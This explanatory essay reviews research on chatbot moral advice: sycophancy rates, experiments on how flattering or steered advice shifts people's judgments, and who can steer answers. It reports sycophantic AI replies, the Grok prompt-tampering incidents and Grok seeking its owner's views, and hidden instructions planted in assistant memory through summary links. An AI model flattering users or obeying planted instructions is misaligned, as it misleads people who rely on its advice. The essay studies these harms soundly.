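Little of this is due to chance, since three repetitions in the chat apps gave the same result for 91% of the pairs. Most research on sycophancy uses the programmers' interface, so it may understate the sycophancy the public gets from three of these four chatbots. The difference might come from system prompts that ask for a warm tone, but Klem and Peters couldn't test this.

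However, clearing both narrators isn't always sycophantic. The models could only answer that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so a model that blamed nobody had to clear both. Each narrator also tells the story selectively, and a fair-minded person who read only one version might also be misled. Nobody gave human readers the same test, so it is unclear how much of the 21% to 45% is flattery.

Klem and Peters also had GPT-4o judge whether longer replies validated users, softened criticism or accepted their framing. All four chat apps scored at least 89% on validation. But two human annotators often disagreed with GPT-4o. In a sample of replies, GPT-4o judged that 53% accepted the user's framing, while the annotators put the share at 31% and 36%. These results are much weaker evidence than those from the paired quarrels.

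In real use, the rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from Claude in March and April 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users pushed back more often when discussing relationships, and conversations with pushback were sycophantic 18% of the time, compared with 9% of those without. A Claude model graded the conversations using a fairly broad definition of sycophancy that included excessive praise, so the figures aren't comparable with Klem and Peters's.

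Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. During training, it generated relationship dilemmas in which users push back, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies. It then tested new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things had changed too. The test might also favour Opus 4.7 somewhat if some of the failures Anthropic selected came from Opus 4.6.

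In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages about economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies and found no general increase in sycophancy over time.

A sycophantic chatbot also doesn't accept every claim of innocence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong got slightly more blame. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) varied the social cues around the same situation and found that emotional pressure and requests for validation often increased sycophancy. Perhaps "Please tell me I'm not a terrible person" invites reassurance, while "I did nothing wrong" sounds arrogant. If so, Dana can't count on a claim of innocence to clear her, but she may find it hard to get an honest answer when she is upset.

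### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out whether sycophancy changes how people judge their own conduct (the preprint reported two, with 1,604 participants). In the first two, participants imagined being the narrator in one of four quarrels where Reddit users had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised the narrator's conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers checked that the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

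Participants who received the flattering advice were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In their letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

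People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them somewhat more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use the same adviser again. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical didn't change its effect on their judgments. Telling them that it came from a person rather than an AI didn't change the effect either, though they trusted the adviser more when they thought it was a person.

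One likely reason for the effect is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. For example, Dana might read four sympathetic paragraphs about her own dilemma without having to imagine her friend signing the mortgage.

The main weakness of the design is that it compared flattery only with criticism, so the results can't show whether flattery made people more self-righteous or criticism made them less so. In the live chats, people's average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and about 4.2 with the critical one. If people who received no advice would have averaged 5.1, criticism caused nearly all of the difference. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read it as implicit approval.

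The advice affected people's judgments of their own conduct. But if the criticism caused most of that effect, a sycophantic chatbot mainly deprives people of a useful correction without making them worse off than before.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot for comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism explains much of the earlier results, but it isn't conclusive, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right or refusing to apologise.

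The same researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and others had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot said they were more likely to act on its advice and became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. Their intellectual humility (readiness to admit they might be wrong) didn't differ from the neutral group's. So the harm seems to be less that people think too highly of themselves than that they find their friends a little disappointing by comparison. Dana may then be less willing to listen to a friend who tells her she should have spoken up.

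All these experiments measured what people said they felt or intended, except for the letters, which are slightly closer to behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices and included a group that had no chat. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common fund. Before deciding, they said which way they were leaning.

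The chatbot was sycophantic, raising an argument 29 percentage points more often when the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no chat. This effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions. Making the chatbot much more sycophantic shrank the effect, but still didn't push people further apart than no chat did. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

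The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains facts and counterarguments that people hadn't considered, and regular users may have learned to discount the flattery. The result is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people's first inclinations. It is weaker evidence about quarrels, because someone deciding how much to give a stranger doesn't have to admit to having hurt anyone. Someone who has hurt another person may be less willing to discount a chatbot's reassurance.

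These studies also differ on how much flattery people want. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. In that case, competition for users gives companies little reason to make their chatbots much more flattering or to remove the flattery they have now.

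## Who can change the advice before it reaches the asker

Flattery and sensitivity to wording both depend on what the asker types, but others can steer a chatbot's advice before the asker types anything. Before Dana opens the app, its developer, the business that runs it, an advertiser or a government may have influenced what the chatbot will tell her about her friend.

### Five points of control

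| Point of control | Who has access | Who gets the changed advice | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and fine-tuning | The developer's staff and contractors, and any business that fine-tunes its own copy | Everyone who uses that model | Staff, and outsiders who compare many answers |
| The developer's written principles | A small team at the developer | Everyone who uses a model trained on them | Any reader, if the developer publishes them |
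| System prompt | Whoever runs the app | Everyone who uses the app | Staff, and users if the replies turn strange |
| Stored memory | The user, the provider, and outsiders who trick the software | Usually one person | The user, by checking the settings |
| Outside documents | Anyone whose page or message the chatbot reads | People whose chatbot reads it | Anyone who inspects the document, and the provider's filters |

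The few people who can alter a model's training can affect everyone who uses the model, whereas a web page, which almost anyone can publish, affects only the conversations in which a chatbot reads it.

Interference in training is hard to detect because outsiders usually have no unaltered version of the model for comparison. The change can also be slight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered a grader's instructions, which produced a small rise in inappropriate agreement that nobody could spot from a single reply.

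The company whose name is on a model may not have done all of its training. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office to federal agencies, suggests asking whether a vendor that didn't develop the model has added its own fine-tuning, filters or system prompts. It also suggests asking about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy other governments. According to the memo, resellers generally have less of this information than the developer. A federal agency can make these disclosures a condition of payment, but someone asking a chatbot for moral advice can't.

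A developer's written principles, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, affect the same users and are easier to inspect. If the principles include respecting people's right to make their own choices, the model may be less likely to tell Dana what to do. Readers can object to that principle when it is published, but they can't easily tell how much it changes the answers, because that depends on how the company uses the document in training.

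Changing a system prompt requires no retraining, so the person who runs an app can do it in minutes. Whether users notice depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the owner of Dana's app adds a line that raises the share of people in her position who are told to keep quiet from 50% to 60% (invented numbers). Each of them gets a single, normal-looking reply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

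$$n \approx 7.84\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from before the change and as many again from after it. Here that is about 385 of each. Few people collect hundreds of answers to one question before they have any reason to be suspicious.

### The Grok incidents

The best-documented changes to a system prompt involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) cites a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

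xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company said that whoever made this one had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It wasn't the first time. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February as well. So by the company's own account, its controls over the prompt failed twice in about three months.

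xAI attributes the July episode to a software mistake, which would mean that nobody intended to steer Grok's answers. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on the night of 7 July had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts on X. The update was live for 16 hours. Among other offensive replies that week, Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

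People noticed both changes quickly because the replies were so strange. If the May instruction had told Grok to favour loyalty in quarrels between friends, Grok would probably have answered the baseball question normally, and people who asked about their friends would have seen nothing odd. The known cases are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones, so they are poor evidence of how often anyone steers a chatbot more carefully.

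Another problem from July 2025 is closer to moral advice. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of how Grok 4 responded when users asked "What do you think?" The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said on the topic, to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the system prompt that called for "independent analysis". Such a search would presumably find nothing from Musk about a personal case like that of Dana's friend, but it might well find his views on divorce or abortion. The owner's public statements could therefore influence the model's answers without anyone planting an instruction.

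### Planted memories and hidden instructions

Some outsiders plant instructions in text that a chatbot may read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction, although it comes from neither the user nor the people who run the app. The text can affect the conversation in which the model reads it, and later ones if it also gets into the chatbot's memory.

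Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that try to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory to advertise themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Typically, a button that offered to summarise a page also carried a hidden instruction for the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source from then on. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and free tools made the technique easy to use.

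These figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked, how many memories changed or how many answers came out differently. Microsoft acknowledges that success varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot. All the instructions promoted a business, and none concerned moral advice. A law firm's planted claim to be an authority on divorce might affect an assistant's answer about whether to leave a husband, but Microsoft didn't test anything like that.

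Microsoft calls the manipulation "invisible", but says most assistants let users view and delete their stored memories, so a user who looks can find a planted entry. Most people have no reason to look, and someone who clicked a summary button may not connect it with advice they get weeks later. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation, but the planted entry can influence the justification too.

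When an instruction is hidden in a web page, the user may have even less to inspect. Microsoft points out that strangers write the comments on reputable sites, so the instruction can appear even on a page she rightly trusts. OpenAI's rule that text from a web page has no authority of its own is meant to stop the model from following such instructions, but it works only as well as the model can distinguish text it was asked to read from instructions it should follow.

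### Government demands

Governments usually can't edit a company's prompts, but they can pressure the people who do, and the US government has done so through purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. Their developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents.

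As one example of bias, the order cites an AI model's moral verdict that a user should not "misgender" someone even if that were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order covers only federal purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect Dana if a company finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same model, though the order doesn't require that.

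The requirements have since become milder in places. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, describes a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause was much improved but said it still left officials some room to pressure vendors. The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that it called compliance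 mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied contract language for enforcing the principles.

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots offered to the public to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and respect "social mores, ethics, and morality". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment.

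A second set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers companion chatbots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the training data for these services must comply with socialist core values. Providers also may not cater excessively to users, which is a kind of sycophancy, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The rules exclude ordinary question-answering services, so if someone in China asks a general chatbot about a friend's affair, probably only the 2023 measures apply.

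*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Chinese paper comparing how the US and China approach companion chatbots, concludes that American law treats AI as a value-neutral tool and leaves the choices to the user, while China stresses building values into the design. Trump's order blurs this contrast. It calls for neutrality, but an official who decides which answers count as ideological is also making a value judgment.

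Most of these cases show only that moral advice could be changed in these ways. The Grok incidents of May and July concerned politics and offensive posts, and the planted memories were advertising. Grok's searches for Musk's views affected its answers to questions of opinion, which could include moral ones. The American order includes an objection to a moral verdict, and China's rules mention morality, but neither is evidence that a chatbot gave anyone different advice about their own life. It is well established, as the third premise holds, that a third party can steer a chatbot's answer without the asker seeing it. How often this happens to moral advice is unknown, and there is little evidence outside experiments in which researchers steer a chatbot on purpose.

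### When steering wrongs the asker

Hidden instructions can improve advice, so the mere fact that someone steered an answer doesn't show that they wronged Dana. It depends partly on whether they manipulated her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their full definition, a manipulator

1. intentionally influences someone's decision,
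2. does so covertly, so that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision, and
3. targets and exploits a weakness in the way the person decides.

Persuasion and coercion fall outside this definition of manipulation because they are open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can assess, and a coercer takes away their other options. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel played, because they didn't understand their own motives when they decided. Susser and colleagues think the main harm is to autonomy, which they called a bedrock principle of liberal democracy in an earlier paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018). They accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified if it does enough good.

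Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In an example borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, someone competing for a promotion tempts a recovering alcoholic colleague to drink, without hiding the reason.

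Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases have usually tried and failed to hide what they were doing. That might be true of the father, but it can't be true of someone who admits what he is doing. Klenk grants that hiddenness has a theoretical use, since it clearly separates manipulation from coercion, and so proposes defining manipulation as careless influence instead. Klenk later preferred the word "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy rather than a schemer. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the test is whether the influencer chose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person.

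*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether a manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. If that is right, the main problem with a steered answer may be that it is bad advice.

The accounts can give different verdicts on chatbots. Suppose Dana's friend has divorced her husband and wonders whether it would be wrong to marry again. Catholic teaching says it would be, unless the Church has annulled the first marriage. If she asks a chatbot whose makers advertise that it follows Catholic teaching, she knows where the answer comes from and can disregard it if she isn't a believer. The influence isn't hidden, so on Susser and colleagues' definition nobody has manipulated her. On Klenk's account, the verdict also depends on how the chatbot replies. If it worked on her guilt about the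 children until she gave in, its makers' openness wouldn't excuse that, just as the father's openness doesn't excuse him.

If the label is removed and the replies stay the same, the friend may take the answer for what any sensible adviser would say, though she will probably work out its Catholic basis if the replies keep citing the catechism. If the makers dropped the label so that more people would trust the advice, they are exploiting her assumption that a machine doesn't take sides, which fits the hidden-influence definition well. If they merely forgot it, they haven't manipulated her, though she is just as poorly informed. Klenk's account seems too lenient here. The makers may sincerely believe the Church's reasons and want her to see them, which is the opposite of indifference, yet they have kept from her something she would want to know before relying on the answer.

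An employer's assistant adds a conflict of interest. An employee might ask it whether to report that her team is overbilling a client, when its system prompt tells it to favour loyalty to the firm. She knows who provides the assistant and may discount what it says, as many people would with the human resources department. But she can't see the instruction, so she doesn't know how much to discount. If the firm announced the instruction to its staff, Susser and colleagues' objection would mostly disappear. Klenk's would remain if the firm chose loyalty to protect itself and not because it thought loyalty was the better reason. Announcing the instruction would still help the employee, who could then take her question elsewhere. The client might be overbilled either way, and that harm falls outside any definition of manipulation that covers only the asker.

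The planted instruction is the easiest case to condemn. Suppose a law firm that profits from long divorces plants an entry in the friend's chatbot naming the firm as an authority on marriage. Microsoft notes that an assistant treats such an entry as the user's own preference, so the friend gets a stranger's advice while believing the chatbot is serving her. The company that runs the chatbot doesn't know about the entry either. But a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' second condition might excuse the law firm, because the friend could find the entry in her settings. "Couldn't easily become aware" must therefore take into account what a person has reason to check, not just what she could find if she knew where to look.

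A general chatbot's default values affect far more people than any of these. If it tells the friend that remarrying is fine because two free adults have chosen it, it is applying a particular view of marriage, and she may not recognise it as one. The developer chose some of these values, but others came from the training text or raters' tastes without anyone choosing them. Susser and colleagues require intent, so the unchosen values can't be manipulation on their account. They could be on Klenk's, because training on approval favours replies that people like, whether or not those replies reveal good reasons. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls a similar risk "unwitting manipulation". Ordinary flattery might then qualify, even if the company never meant to deceive anyone. Calling flattery manipulation stretches the word a good deal, but it identifies a real fault in training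 on approval.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots' default answers to political questions lean left. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 contested issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures depend on which issues the testers pick and who decides what counts as left-leaning. They also don't show how a chatbot would advise someone about a marriage, where political labels fit poorly.

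### The objection that no adviser is neutral

If default values count as steering, every adviser steers, and a complaint about steered chatbots can look like a complaint about advice in general. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", made a similar argument. In Susser and colleagues' summary, anyone who designs the setting in which others choose can't help influencing them, and so might as well influence them for the better. A chatbot has to mention one consideration before another. Even if it gave the friend no verdict and told her the decision was hers, it would be treating remarriage as a matter of personal choice, a view the Catholic Church rejects.

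The objection is right that perfect neutrality isn't possible, and the American attempt to require it has run into this difficulty. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the cuts to the federal clause reflect "how unworkable this requirement is". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made a related complaint about the demand for truthfulness. According to 商傳媒, it argued that models can't guarantee perfect accuracy because their answers are probabilistic.

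But having values is different from concealing who chose them. A priest probably has firmer views on remarriage than any chatbot, but the friend knows he is a priest. She can guess what he will say, allow for it, and ask someone else if she wants another view. The makers of the unlabelled chatbot and the law firm both deny her that chance. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction between nudges. A nutrition label influences shoppers openly and helps them think, whereas a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on diners not noticing. The cafeteria's arrangement needs a justification that the label doesn't, though any benefit to the diners may provide one. Trump's order also allows for this distinction, since it permits ideological judgments that the user can readily find.

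Knowing who chose the values also makes the asker more likely to catch a steered answer, but disclosure has limits. An adviser who is open about bad values still gives bad advice, and some people will follow it because they share those values. If the values emerged from training, there may be nobody to name as having chosen them. A developer can publish its principles and describe the people who rated the replies, but it can't list every moral opinion its model picked up in training, because it doesn't know them all. It can at least avoid telling users that the model has no moral opinions.

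## Whether the advice changes people's moral judgments

Steered advice does little harm if people ignore it. Suppose Dana is inclined to tell her friend about an affair, and a chatbot advises her to keep quiet. She might change her mind or tell her friend anyway. To find out how often people follow such advice, researchers give randomly chosen groups opposite advice about the same case and compare their judgments afterwards. Most of these experiments use dilemmas in which the participants have nothing at stake. This keeps flattery from affecting the results, but it also makes the experiments a weaker guide to choices like Dana's.

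### Opposite advice about the same dilemma

In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel and colleagues showed Americans either the switch dilemma or the bridge dilemma, and an answer arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from a moral adviser. Participants then made their own judgment. The table shows the share who approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge.

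| Named source | Advice in favour | Advice against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral adviser | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

The advice reversed the majority view even when people knew that a chatbot had written it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that the effect was almost the same whichever source they named. This fits the results for the switch dilemma, where the source made no detectable difference (p = 0.62), but it fits the bridge dilemma less well. There the gap was 38 points when people knew the adviser was a chatbot and 55 points when they didn't, and the p-value for the difference was 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot may have made people somewhat more resistant.

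The experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so it can't show whether the advice for pushing, the advice against it, or both changed people's judgments. In a later study, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that 27% of their Japanese participants approved of the push before they had seen any argument. If the Americans started from a similar level, the advice against pushing would have changed hardly anyone's mind, and nearly the whole gap would have come from people persuaded by ChatGPT's advice to push.

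A more serious problem is that the researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, leaving out everyone who couldn't say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had registered this rule in advance, according to the published version, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, so they didn't choose it to improve the result. But people who skimmed the advice and ignored it were more likely to fail the check than people who took it seriously. If the advice had no effect on the 59% who failed, and they dropped out equally from every group, the gap across all 1,851 people would be about 16 points instead of 38.

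Krügel and colleagues also argue that people underestimate the influence. Asked whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% said yes. This sounds like denial, but it could be roughly accurate. Suppose a share $b$ would have approved of the push unadvised, somewhere between 25% and 63%. The favourable advice then changed the minds of at least $63-b$ percent of its readers, and the unfavourable advice at least $b-25$ percent. With groups of equal size, the average is

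$$\frac{(63-b)+(b-25)}{2} = 19$$

So about 81% could truthfully say that ChatGPT's advice had made no difference to their judgment of the bridge dilemma.

The better evidence comes from using each person's own account to work out how they would have judged without advice. If people knew whether the advice had influenced them, these hypothetical judgments would have been about the same in every group. Instead, they still leaned towards the advice the person had read, so some of the people who denied being influenced were almost certainly wrong. Participants also thought others were more easily swayed than they were, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

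*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) built on this work with two studies and 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again influenced moral decisions roughly as much as an expert's did, but it didn't change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. Outside morality, advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect either. People who worry a lot about being wrong were more likely to follow advice from both ChatGPT and the expert, but trust in AI didn't predict who would follow ChatGPT.

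### Whether the reasons matter

*Justification optional*, a follow-up by the same team with 1,269 participants, found that people accepted ChatGPT's advice just as readily without an ethical justification as with one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser. These results suggest that good arguments were not the reason people followed ChatGPT.

The team suggests that advice offers an escape from the dilemma. Someone who has to choose between killing one person and letting five die finds both options awful and wants to stop thinking about them, so almost any advice will do. If this is right, the participants were showing a rather desperate moral deference instead of weighing ChatGPT's case, and a chatbot wouldn't need clever arguments to influence them.

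A less gloomy explanation is that the arguments about the trolley are short and fairly obvious. A person who reads "you should push him" can fill in "because five lives are more than one", so the written justification adds nothing new. Arguments could matter more on a question like Dana's, where the reasons depend on details she might have overlooked, such as the house purchase.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did find that reasons made a difference. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people heard a group give wrong answers before giving their own. They asked 165 people in Russia to judge 18 moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from four actors on a video call, from a supposed AI that gave only its choice, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification.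 The AI's answers were actually recorded messages in a robotic voice, played by an assistant. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people think is right.

The researchers scored how far each person's answers were from full conformity, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The AI that gave reasons had clearly more influence than the one that didn't, and its influence did not differ significantly from the human majority's. But with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

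Participants answered aloud and then wrote their answer on a private form. Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time with the human majority, but only 2.6% of the time with the AI that gave reasons. People seem to have gone along with the group to avoid standing out, while those who agreed with the AI mostly meant it. People don't have to save face in front of a machine, so a chatbot that changes what someone says has probably changed what they think, at least for the moment.

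The paper is inconsistent about which way people's judgments moved. Its methods section describes the scripted answers as deontological, but its discussion describes the AI as pushing people towards utilitarian answers. This inconsistency affects any claim about the direction of the change, but not the finding about reasons.

The two results on reasons can both be right. People who are torn may be swayed by advice without reasons, but people may need reasons to accept advice that contradicts what they already believe. "Push him" is one side of a familiar debate, even with no reason attached. An AI that gives a dozen strange answers in a row without explanation looks broken, and participants told interviewers that it was "a soulless machine" or hadn't finished its training. If so, there is a limit to how far a steered chatbot could move people with verdicts alone, but the limit matters less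 in practice because chatbots nearly always give reasons.

### Who changes their mind

Tamura and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a chatbot's argument against a judgment they had already made. First, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judged both trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale. The experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it from five perspectives. The participant read the argument aloud and judged again.

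In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants reversed their judgment, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did. These are large shares for a single argument, but they are better read as an upper limit on its effect. The scale had no midpoint, so moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Every participant also saw a counterargument, so it is impossible to tell how many would have changed their answer just from being asked again. Participants were also reminded of their answer and made to read out five objections to it, which is a fairly strong hint to reconsider.

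Older people reversed their judgments somewhat more often than students did (39% compared with 23% in the switch dilemma, and 41% compared with 32% in the bridge dilemma), but the difference across both dilemmas could have been chance (p = 0.08). In the bridge dilemma, the older people who changed sides had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they were using the chatbot to avoid difficult thinking. Another possible explanation is that chatbots were new to most of them, since only 12% of the older group had ever used one like ChatGPT, compared with 84% of the students. The researchers hadn't registered the study in advance, and they describe their tests as exploratory.

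People's existing doubts best predicted whether they would change sides. Those who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to switch in both dilemmas, and those less confident in their first answer were more likely to do so in the switch dilemma. Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots made a detectable difference. Ikeda found a similar result for trust, which suggests that general scepticism about AI offers little protection.

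In ordinary use, someone who is sure what to do seldom asks a chatbot. If Dana asks one, she is probably unsure, and so more like the participants who gave way than the ones who held firm. But unlike anyone judging the case of the man on the bridge, she knows the person involved. She has known her friend for years and can picture how she would react, which gives her something to weigh against the advice.

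### Chatbots that argue for a moral theory

A single piece of advice might change one of a person's answers without changing their moral outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, looked for a broader change. They instructed GPT-4o to reason from either deontological or utilitarian principles, much as a company could with a system prompt. They then measured people's moral leanings with a method called process dissociation.

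In an ordinary dilemma, someone who refuses to push the stranger may care a great deal about not harming people, or may just not care much about the five on the track. The method separates these motives by using pairs of dilemmas about similar harmful acts. In an *incongruent* dilemma, the harm produces the best outcome overall, so utilitarian and deontological considerations conflict. For example, a guard could injure a prisoner to find a bomb that would kill dozens of people. In a *congruent* dilemma, the harm does too little good to be worth it, so both considerations count against it. In this version, the bomb would only splash people with paint.

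The model assumes that utilitarian considerations decide a person's answer with probability $U$. When they don't, deontological considerations decide it with probability $D$, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma the person therefore rejects the harm with probability $U+(1-U)D$, and in an incongruent one with probability $(1-U)D$. Subtracting one from the other gives

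$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})$$

and dividing gives

$$D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects the harm in 90% of congruent and 60% of incongruent dilemmas has $U = 0.30$ and $D = 0.60/0.70 \approx 0.86$. Suppose that after talking to a chatbot they reject it in 80% of incongruent dilemmas and still 90% of congruent ones. $U$ falls to 0.10, while $D$ rises only to 0.89. On this model, the main change is that they give less weight to outcomes, although they may appear to have become much stricter about harm.

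Lyu and colleagues had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then judged it again. They exchanged between two and three messages per dilemma on average. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The table gives the average score on the leaning each chatbot promoted, rescaled so that the average over all groups and sessions is about zero and one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

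| Chatbot | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

About 70% of the first shift and 80% of the second remained after two weeks. By then the two groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.73 in utilitarian leaning. A difference of 0.53 means the average person in the higher group scores above about 70% of the lower group. These figures compare one steered chatbot with another, so each chatbot alone may have had a smaller effect. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so it is hard to explain the difference by anything other than the chatbots' influence.

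Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but they tested participants on the same dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbots. Someone who concluded with the chatbot's help that the guard may injure the prisoner could simply remember that conclusion two weeks later. That would still be a lasting change of mind about 20 cases, but it wouldn't show that the person now approaches new cases as a utilitarian would. Including new dilemmas in the last session would have done much to settle this.

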